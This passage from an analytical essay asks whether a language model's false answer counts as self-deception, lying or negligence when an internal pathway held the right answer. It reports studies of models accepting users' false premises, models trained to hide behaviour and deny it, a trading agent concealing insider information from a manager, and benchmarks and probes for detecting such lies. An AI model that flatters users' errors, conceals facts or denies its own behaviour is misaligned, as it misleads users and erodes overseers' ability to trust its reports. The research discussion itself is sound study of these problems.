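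One of his examples is Don, whose article a journal has rejected. Don hopes the journal was wrong, and as he reads the comments he decides that the referees misunderstood him. A few weeks later, in a more impartial mood, he sees that they were right. Until then, he was not hiding from himself a belief that they were right.

Mele also describes an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine puts women at risk of a serious disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little, while the difference among men was much smaller. When the article described a milder danger, the difference among women disappeared. The heavy consumers may have looked harder for flaws in the article, or read it less carefully. Either way, the threat could have affected their conclusion without them first believing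 the article and then suppressing that belief.

Mele suggests that in the voice experiment, the skin may react to a weaker signal than it takes to form any belief, conscious or unconscious. If so, the experiment no longer supports the belief reading, because an internal signal for the right answer and a sincere report of the wrong one would be compatible with having only one belief. Mele doesn't rule out contradictory beliefs, but he says nobody has produced convincing evidence of them in a case of self-deception.

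Some philosophers think Mele's account leaves out the most interesting cases. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) describes Ellen, who says she is doing well in biology but won't look at her test results, ignores her teacher's emails and dreads opening them. Mele can reply that she believes she is doing well but also thinks there is a significant chance that she isn't. His critics find this too weak when someone's behaviour seriously conflicts with what they say. Others hold that self-deceivers are in between believing and not believing, which would make them a precedent for the in-between reading instead.

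Sackeim and Gur (1997), in *Flavors of self-deception*, raise a different objection by asking how people can stop processing threatening information unless they recognise that it is threatening. Gregg and Mahadevan (2014), in *Self-Deception*, offer a possible answer. People throw away junk mail without opening it because they can recognise it from the envelope. Similarly, a hint that a thought is unwelcome may be enough to stop someone from pursuing it, so the thought never develops into a belief that could compete with the welcome one. Something similar may have happened in the study of sycophantic agreement, where the user's opinion redirected the model's search before any right answer emerged at the last position.

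### Correcting a date, then going along with it

Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, report behaviour that looks more like denial than the behaviour on the iPhone prompt does. They assembled 300 requests that each contain a false claim. One asks for the main features of Tesla's Model S when it launched in 2008, but the actual launch was in 2012. DeepSeek-V3.2 corrected the date when the request stood alone. When the user added that this was for a literature review and asked for formal prose covering only what they had outlined, it described a public debut in 2008.

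| Model | Corrected the claim in the plain request | Of those, accepted it in at least one longer version |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 96.3% | 89.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 93.7% | 84.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 80.0% | 82.9% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 92.0% | 81.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.3% | 47.4% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 97.0% | 46.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 99.0% | 31.0% |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 98.7% | 19.3% |

The last column needs careful reading because Chen and colleagues tried up to ten longer versions of each request and counted the request as a failure if the model failed on any one of them. In a separate test, which seems to use one longer version per claim, GPT-5.1 accepted 30% of the claims and Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted 4%.

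Background about the user, such as a thesis or a deadline, made almost no difference. Of the ingredients tested separately, wording that discouraged extra comment had the largest average effect. When a request told GPT-5.1 to state the claim as fact and leave out caveats, it complied 90% of the time. Telling it to ignore safety guidelines and not question the premise lowered this to 38%. Many of these models may therefore have left out the correction because the user had more or less asked them to, much as "Redefine" may be a request to answer "Google".

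To find out where the correction gets lost, Chen and colleagues examined Qwen3.5-9B on 134 claims that it corrected in the plain request and accepted in a longer one. At the position of the false claim, the activations were nearly identical in both versions. The claim's words were also about as improbable to the model in both, with a correlation of 0.96. At the last position, where the reply begins, the activations overlapped in the early layers and separated most clearly between layers 11 and 23 of 32. In early layers, attention from the last position to the false claim was also only about 60% as strong in the longer version. Chen and colleagues conclude that the model registers the error in both cases and that the failure happens when it selects a response.

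The evidence that the model registers the error is weaker than it looks. A language model processes text from left to right, so the activations at the false claim can't depend on instructions that come after it, such as those about style and scope in the Tesla request. That alone would make the activations at that position similar in the two versions. The matched improbability could also come from rare names or odd phrasing, and Chen and colleagues don't report a comparison with true claims. The separation in the middle layers may reflect the extra instructions rather than a decision to go along with the claim, because all the requests in one group had those instructions and none in the other group did.

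They also tried to bring the corrections back. They averaged the difference between the activations for the plain and longer versions across 30 new pairs of requests, and added it at layer 11 while the model wrote its reply. Qwen's correction rate on the 134 claims rose from 0% to 58.2%, including replies that only expressed doubt. In a smaller test, the same method reached 50%, compared with 10% for a random direction. But it also lowered Qwen's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning from 78% to 61%.

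A second method finds the false claim by looking for words that receive much more attention in late layers than in early ones. It then adds the average of their activations to the last position, near the end of the network. This produced corrections for 32.8% of the claims. The rate was 43% for claims that got a detail wrong about something real and 14.5% for claims that described an invented event.

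The first method's direction runs from requests with extra instructions to requests without them, so it may work by weakening the instruction not to comment. The second method's results are more suggestive, because a wrong date can clash with a stored one, while an invented event has no stored counterpart. But Chen and colleagues didn't look for "2012" in the activations. Their plain requests show that the models can usually produce the correction, but we don't know whether the right date was active while a model wrote about 2008, or whether any component inhibited it.

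### Do models meet the four conditions?

Gur and Sackeim's first condition for self-deception requires contradictory beliefs, so it can't be used to show that the losing answer is a belief. Showing that takes other evidence, such as whether the model uses the answer in its reasoning elsewhere. The winning answer would have to be a belief too. A model may describe a 2008 launch for someone's literature review without believing what it writes.

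The second condition is easier to check in a model than in a person, because researchers can watch "Apple" and "Google" both gain support within one forward pass. But their both gaining support meets the condition only if both answers are beliefs.

A natural substitute for awareness is the model's ability to report the losing answer. Gur and Sackeim interviewed their students afterwards, and an experimenter could ask a model that has just described the 2008 launch whether anything in its reply was false. If it gave 2012 as the correct date, it would be more like someone who knew the truth and kept quiet than like a self-deceiver, although it might have retrieved the date only when asked. If it couldn't give the date but a probe could read "2012" from its activations, it would come closer to meeting the awareness condition. But its failure to report the date would also remove one of the usual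 signs of belief.

Chen and colleagues' results don't settle whether the models could report the error. With an added instruction to check the user's facts, Qwen corrected only 20.5% of the 134 claims, and the instruction didn't help Llama. The error may have been hard for the models to report, but the user had also asked them to leave out extra comment, so a model could have left the error out even if it was able to name it.

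Motive is the hardest condition of self-deception to apply to a language model. RLHF could supply part of one, and Chen and colleagues note that earlier research has linked it to agreement with users, though they treat the effect of task instructions as a separate problem. But a self-deceiver's motive has to explain why she is unaware of a belief. The ratings used in RLHF reward what a model says, so they can explain why it would leave a correction out of its reply, but they don't obviously explain why it would hide the correction from itself. If training also changes how the model searches for an answer, the right answer may never come up, and then there may be no active belief to hide.

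A motive can also change what people do without their believing that it does. Mele discusses an experiment by Quattrone and Tversky in which people kept an arm in cold water for as long as they could bear it. Some were then told that tolerating it for longer was a sign of a healthy heart, and others were told the opposite. On a second try, people shifted in the direction they had been told was healthy, and most denied that they had tried to. Quattrone and Tversky concluded that many of them also believed, without being aware of it, that they had tried. Mele replies that the wish for a good result could have changed what they did without their believing, at any level, that they were trying to get one. Training could similarly make a model agreeable without the model representing either the pressure to agree or the fact it leaves out.

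### Agreeing with a user and copying a redefinition

A model that agrees with a user's mistake resembles a self-deceiver more than GPT-2 does when it copies "Google". When a user says that Sydney is the capital of Australia and asks whether that's right, the user's answer and the model's stored answer concern the same proposition, and the prompt has no word like "Redefine" to make the false answer appropriate. Training may also have favoured agreement with users, whereas GPT-2's developers trained it only to predict web text.

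The comparison fits Mele's account, though, not Gur and Sackeim's. A user's opinion that redirects the model's search for an answer resembles a wish that biases how a person handles evidence. Pandey's attention heads, which respond to false claims even when the model agrees with those claims, might correspond to a suspicion. Mele later added the condition that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance of being wrong. A signal in the model that "Sydney" is wrong is a little like that belief, but without the awareness.

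Mele's account also requires the self-deceiver to end up believing the falsehood. To check this in a model, an experimenter could let it agree about Sydney and then ask where to find Australia's parliament. If the model answers Sydney, it may have come to believe the mistake, as Don came to believe his view of the referees. If it answers Canberra, it was probably only going along with the user, which is more like deceiving others than deceiving oneself.

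## Is a wrong answer dishonest when a pathway carrying the right one lost?

If a model agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital, then sends him to Canberra to see parliament, it probably didn't believe what it said about Sydney. But it hasn't necessarily lied. People sometimes say things they don't believe without lying, for example when they misspeak or act in a play.

### Honesty, lying and deception

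Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, define a truthful and an honest system by what must hold for every statement $S$ it makes:

$$\text{truthful: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow S \text{ is true} \qquad\qquad \text{honest: } \text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S)$$

By this formula, an honest speaker must believe what she says, and lacking a contrary belief isn't enough. If the model has no belief about Australia's capital, "Sydney" fails the test just as it would if the model believed the capital was Canberra. So on the candidate reading, a false answer is honest only if the model believes the answer that won.

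The formula also leaves out motive. A passenger who means to tell the driver "left" but says "right" fails its test, though nobody would call her dishonest. It is safer to call this a *mismatch* between statement and belief, and to ask separately whether there was anything wrong with it.

Lying requires more than giving an answer that differs from the one a losing pathway carried. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) explains that a person can lie only by making a statement, and that on the most common definition she must believe the statement to be false. *Lying and Deception* gives the standard philosophical definition, which adds an intention to deceive. Some philosophers have recently dropped the intention but still require an assertion. On their view, a student can lie by denying that he cheated even if he knows that his teacher watched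 him do it.

To deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that you don't hold yourself. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) sets out a formal version of this definition that Ward and others had developed for AI systems. In this version, an agent believes a claim if it acts as though it had observed that the claim was true, and would have acted differently if it had observed that it was false.

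On this definition, an agent can't believe a claim and its denial at once. To believe the denial, it would have to act as it would if it observed that the claim was false, and an agent that believes the claim doesn't act that way. The definition therefore rules out the contradictory beliefs that Bendaña and Mandelbaum attribute to people in the warehouse experiment, at least within a single decision.

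Sahbane and colleagues illustrate the definitions with a small game. A player is strong with probability 0.9 and otherwise weak, and only that player knows which. The player defends or retreats, and an opponent attacks only if the player retreats. The player gets 2 points for avoiding an attack and 1 point for acting according to its strength (defending if strong, retreating if weak). A weak player gets 2 points for defending and 1 for retreating, so it defends. If the opponent never attacked, the weak player would get 3 points for retreating and would retreat. It therefore defends to prevent the attack, which makes the effect on the opponent intentional.

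The weak player sees that it is weak, but it would defend whether it was weak or strong, so by the definition it has no belief about which it is. It still counts as a deceiver because a deceiver only has to lack the false belief, whereas a liar has to believe that what he says is false.

The difference between lying and deceiving matters for the candidate reading. If a model has no belief about the capital of Australia, it can't lie about it on the standard definition, but it could still deceive a user about it. We have no grounds to accuse GPT-2 of deception on the iPhone prompt, because there is no sign that it outputs "Google" for its effect on a reader.

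Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) give a newer definition, based on degrees of belief, in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They call an answer honest if the agent considers no other answer more probable, given what it has observed. In one of their examples, a football referee wrongly thinks that his linesmen have taken bribes, so he discounts their correct report that a player was onside and rules the player offside. His call is false but honest, because he doesn't consider onside more probable than offside.

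The referee received the right answer and ruled against it, much as "Apple" loses to another answer in the iPhone prompt. If a pathway relates to the model as a linesman does to the referee, the model's wrong output is an honest mistake. But to apply the definition, we need the model's probability that Apple developed the iPhone, and the invented 12% was only the probability that "Apple" comes next.

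### When probe and output confidently disagree

By 2023, several researchers had found that probes judged facts more accurately than models' own answers did, and some compared the difference to deception. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Dissonance*, checked how often the comparison was apt in GPT2-XL and GPT-J, both small by today's standards. They used yes-or-no questions from web searches (BoolQ), science exam questions (SciQ), and true and false factual claims (CREAK). All three tests offered two possible answers. These are the percentages that each method got right:

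| Dataset | GPT2-XL's answers | Probe on GPT2-XL | GPT-J's answers | Probe on GPT-J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 61.8 | 62.9 | 61.8 | 62.5 |
| SciQ | 76.1 | 78.8 | 84.1 | 88.6 |
| CREAK | 51.1 | 63.5 | 50.4 | 71.0 |

Liu and colleagues then sorted the disagreements on individual questions by confidence. In *confabulation*, the model is confidently wrong and the probe is uncertain. In *heterogeneity*, one of the two is confidently right and the other is uncertain. They reserved "deception", in quotation marks, for cases where the probe is confidently right and the model is confidently wrong. In their example, the model gives "yes" a 70% probability when asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer, while the probe gives that answer a 90% chance of being incorrect.

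Most disagreements were confabulation or heterogeneity. Only CREAK produced a significant number of "deception" cases, and the probe was also often confidently wrong on that dataset. The models' answers on CREAK were barely better than chance, so a misplaced threshold may explain many of these cases. Liu and colleagues suspected that a better prompt would change the CREAK results.

Part of the probes' advantage came from their training. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on the same kind of questions, its answers became more accurate than the probe on the original model for SciQ and CREAK, but not for BoolQ. Combining the probe's probabilities with the model's also beat the probe alone in four of the six tests, so the model's answers contained information the probe had missed.

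Liu and colleagues call confident disagreement necessary but not sufficient for a model to believe one thing and choose to say another. It may not even be necessary, since a person can lie about something she is only fairly sure of, and a simple probe can miss what a model represents.

The nearest comparison for newer models is Villuri and colleagues' logic task, where the probe's advantage over the output scores almost vanished between the 0.6B and 8B versions of Qwen3. Other researchers now train models to lie to get clearer cases to study. *Did you lie?* (2026) describes 13 such models, built from Qwen 3.5 27B and Qwen 3.6 27B. One type dodges requests that could increase animal suffering, such as those for meat recipes. The models discuss their hidden behaviour in their written reasoning and deny it when asked. According to *Telling FIBS* (2026), the best probe from that study reached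 a median AUC of 0.75 across the seven types of model.

Written reasoning provides much better evidence than a probe does that a model has the information it denies. But the model writes that reasoning over many forward passes, and a detector trained on such cases may only recognise lies that a model has spelled out. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) gives this as a reason not to rely on written reasoning to label examples. A recall pathway that loses within a single forward pass leaves no written reasoning.

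### Four wrong answers

The table applies the three readings to four ways a model can output a falsehood while something inside it supports the true answer. "Mismatch" has the meaning given above.

| What the model does | Belief reading | In-between reading | Candidate reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows "Redefine" and answers "Google" | Compliance | Compliance | Compliance |
| Agrees with a user that Sydney is Australia's capital | Mismatch, and a lie if the model means to mislead | Partly insincere | Error, if the model believes "Sydney" |
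| Repeats that breaking a mirror brings seven years' bad luck | Mismatch, if the model believes the correction | Unsettled | Error, or a claim with no belief behind it |
| Names BMW as the maker of the Volvo B58 | Mismatch, like a slip of the tongue | Unsettled | Error |

The readings agree about the redefinition because the model isn't asserting anything about real iPhones. The wording of such a prompt can matter, though. When Smith and colleagues told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival model, they found it very hard to make Gemini drop the claim, and they concluded that the prompt had probably changed what Gemini believed about itself. Telling it to "pretend" to be Qwen didn't have this effect. "Redefine" seems closer to "pretend". But if a prompt does change a model's belief, the false answer that follows is honest, so it isn't a lie on either reading.

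The case for dishonesty is strongest when the model agrees with the user's mistake about Sydney, because the user wants to know the answer and the model's reply is an assertion. If the losing pathway's answer counts as a belief, the model has told the user something it believes to be false. This doesn't show that it meant to mislead. Smith and colleagues describe a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then goes out and plays. The dog may have learned only that whining gets the door opened, with no thought of what its owner believes. The model may likewise have learned only that agreement earns approval. And if the user's opinion redirected the model's search, as Chen, Ying and colleagues found with multiple-choice questions, the right answer may not even have been active.

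The belief reading has more trouble with a common misconception than with the iPhone prompt. There was reason to count "Apple" as the model's belief because the weights store its link to the iPhone, while "Google" came from the prompt. With the broken mirror, training supplied both the superstition and its correction. Shkolnikov (2026) points out in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* that a model can repeat a misconception because training made the false continuation more probable, without intending to deceive. To find out which answer the model believes, we would have to see which one it relies on, for example when it advises someone who has just broken a mirror. If it relies on neither, it has asserted something it has no view about, which fails Evans and colleagues' test of honesty but isn't a lie.

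Suppose that in the Volvo example the model believes the correct answer while it outputs "BMW". It would resemble a father who calls his daughter by her sister's name. What he says clearly differs from what he believes, but he didn't choose the wrong name or want anyone to accept it, so he hasn't lied.

The comparison is imperfect because the father corrects himself as soon as he hears the wrong name, whereas a model that answers "BMW" may go on to describe BMW's factories. That would look more like an honest mistake than a slip.

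A wrong answer is more like a slip when the program draws a token at random. Shkolnikov gave Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B factual records, such as an equipment log with seven warnings, and asked whether there were more than five. In most of the 480 situations tested for each model, the sampling rule excluded the false answer. It left that answer available in 123 situations for Gemma and 31 for Qwen. About one in five answers in those situations was false, sometimes even though the model had given the true answer a higher score. In the iPhone prompt, by contrast, "Google" has the highest score, so its selection is not an accident of sampling.

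### What evidence of deception has to show

Anyone who builds a deception detector has to test it on examples of deception and honesty. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers lack examples they can label with confidence, because the label depends on what the model believes and wants. With animals, we can often work out beliefs from goals, or goals from beliefs. If a dog wants food and runs to the kitchen, it probably believes there is food in the kitchen. With a language model, both are uncertain.

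A chatbot also does little except produce text, so we can rarely check its words against its actions. An AI agent would be easier to judge. If it told a user that Australia's capital was Sydney, but booked him a flight to Canberra when asked to arrange a visit to parliament, the booking would be strong evidence that it believed the capital was Canberra.

Some researchers try to define deception without intention. The survey *AI Deception* (2025) counts a signal as deceptive if the receiver forms a belief that differs from the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and thereby benefits or could benefit the sender. This definition still depends on what the sender believes, so the three readings would still disagree about when a model deceives. Smith and colleagues note that looking for known falsehoods instead of deception has the same problem, because "known" also depends on belief.

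Shkolnikov illustrates deceptive-looking output with a machine that tosses two coins. One decides whether it announces that it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it announces that it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, it announces that it will trade and not admit it. Nothing in the machine picks these words for their effect on anyone, though the text alone makes it look deceitful.

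To test whether that effect plays a part in a language model, Shkolnikov varied what the listener knew. In the scenario, a trading agent had received secret information about a merger, and a manager called Amy would read its answer to a question about this. Both models favoured concealment more when Amy didn't already know, by 33 percentage points in Gemma and 13 in Qwen. The effect's size depended heavily on the question's wording. With positive wording it was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen, but with negative wording it was only 8 and 1.

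The same method would work for the question about Sydney. If a model agrees with the mistake just as readily when the user says he already knows the right answer and is only testing it, the agreement probably isn't meant to mislead him. If the model agrees less readily in that case, that is some evidence that the agreement is meant to mislead, although the model might also have learned from stories that people seldom deny what their listener already knows.

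Shkolnikov would also want to know where the deceptive strategy came from. Explicitly telling the trading agent to attribute its trade to public analysis raised the preference for concealment by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving it only a motive to conceal. This result is more relevant to whether a model has its own agenda than to whether its statement is a lie, since an employee who lies on instructions still lies. Shkolnikov's own definition of deceit allows someone else to supply the objective.

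His warning about later reports applies more directly to losing answers. A model told to choose a number secretly and reply only "DONE" may say 7 when later asked for the number. But the earlier text is the same whether the model goes on to say 7 or 3, so the model can't have chosen 7 at the start. Shkolnikov makes a similar objection to *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, a study of 16 leading models that infers a model's belief partly from its answer to a later, easier question.

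The objection is weaker for a stored fact, because the weights link Canberra to Australia throughout the conversation, whereas they contain no secret 7. But if the model later answers "Canberra", that doesn't show that the fact was active when it said "Sydney".

Finding a losing answer would not by itself show that the model lied. A detector that raised an alarm whenever the right answer lost could raise one in all four rows of the table, including the one where the model was only following an instruction.

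### How a benchmark decides what a model believes

*The MASK Benchmark* tries to establish what a model believes before judging whether it lied. A pressure prompt gives the model a reason to state a falsehood, for example in a press statement. The researchers then ask about the same fact in three neutral prompts, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. Another language model extracts the answer from each reply, and a program compares the answers. If the neutral answers agree with one another and contradict what the model said under pressure, the researchers count the pressured statement as a lie. If the neutral answers conflict with one another, they label the case "no belief" and don't penalize the model.

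The researchers tried to choose situations in which a false statement would plausibly deceive somebody, but they didn't check for an intention to mislead in each case. They left out silly requests, such as to say that the Moon is made of cheese, and prompts that offer new evidence, which might change what the model believes. The iPhone prompt probably wouldn't qualify under these rules. Among the models of early 2025, the share of lies ranged from 26.6% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2.

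An invented example shows how the labels depend on a view of belief. Out of 100 pressure prompts, a model contradicts its usual neutral answer in 50. In 20 of those 50 cases, its neutral answers aren't fully consistent, so the benchmark records 30 lies. Now suppose that further training makes all the neutral answers consistent but leaves the answers under pressure unchanged. The benchmark records 50 lies, and the model appears to have become less honest. (Excluding "no belief" cases from the total reduces this problem, and *The MASK Benchmark* does so in one of its analyses.)

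On the belief reading, the 30 answers originally labeled as lies still count as lies, provided that the model asserted the falsehoods and meant to mislead. Some of the other 20 may also be lies, because a model can store a fact and still fail to produce it consistently. On the in-between reading, some of those 20 may be mixed profiles, and the 30 also need rechecking, because all the consistency checks take place without the pressure.

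The candidate reading casts the most doubt on the labels. If a model has beliefs only relative to a prompt, its neutral answers show what it believes in a neutral conversation, and comparing them with its answer under pressure doesn't show that it was dishonest. Someone who infers one belief from a model's behaviour across many prompts could keep most of the labels.

The models' own reports give the benchmark some support. When the researchers took GPT-4o out of its assigned role and asked whether its earlier statement was true, its reply matched their label in 83.6% of the cases where it had been clearly honest or dishonest. This suggests the right answer was still available to GPT-4o, but not that it meant to mislead anyone.

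One group of prompts has no neutral question. These prompts privately give the model facts that it then has an incentive to deny, according to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025). Smith and colleagues discuss one in which the model plays a secret service agent whose president asks about a security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that all the documents were secure, and described its rigid posture and unflinching gaze. The benchmark would count this as dishonest, but it reads more like fiction, and a novelist who wrote the same scene wouldn't be lying.

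### Carelessness, indifference and lack of candour

A false answer can be a serious fault without being a lie. Evans and colleagues propose that AI systems should avoid *negligent falsehoods*, statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when an AI system of the time should have been able to recognise this. This standard applies regardless of why the system made the statement.

A losing answer is useful evidence of negligence on all three readings. If a model used as a medical assistant copies a wrong dose from a document, but gives the right dose without the document, it could probably have avoided the mistake. We can say this without deciding whether it believed the right dose. But a system could also be negligent without a losing answer, if other systems of its time would have caught the error.

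*Indifference to truth* is a better description of a model that agrees with whatever the user thinks. Evans and colleagues call a false statement by an AI system a "lie" if some process has strongly selected it for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. They acknowledge that this departs from ordinary usage, because it requires neither belief nor intention. One test for this indifference is to tell the model in one conversation that Australia's capital is Sydney and in another that it is Canberra. If the model agrees both times, its answers follow the user and not the facts. Developers can measure this and train against it without knowing what the model believes.

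Evans and colleagues also explain why a rule that required only honesty could backfire. If training rewards a false statement and penalises any mismatch between statement and belief, a system can meet both conditions by coming to believe the falsehood. Similarly, an engineer could remove the mismatch in a model's answer about Sydney by deleting "Canberra" from the model, but the answer would still be false.

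*Lack of candour* covers what a model leaves out. Asked about the features of Tesla's Model S at its 2008 launch, a language model could list real features of the car and never mention that it launched in 2012. The model would have said nothing false, and on the encyclopedia's account nobody can lie by omission. *The MASK Benchmark* accordingly counts omissions as evasion, though it acknowledges that they can also manipulate what a user believes.

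The choice of reading matters here too, because a speaker can be less than candid only about information she has. On the belief reading, the model withheld the right date from the user. On the candidate reading, it may have had no date to withhold, and its fault would be carelessness in not checking the date it received.
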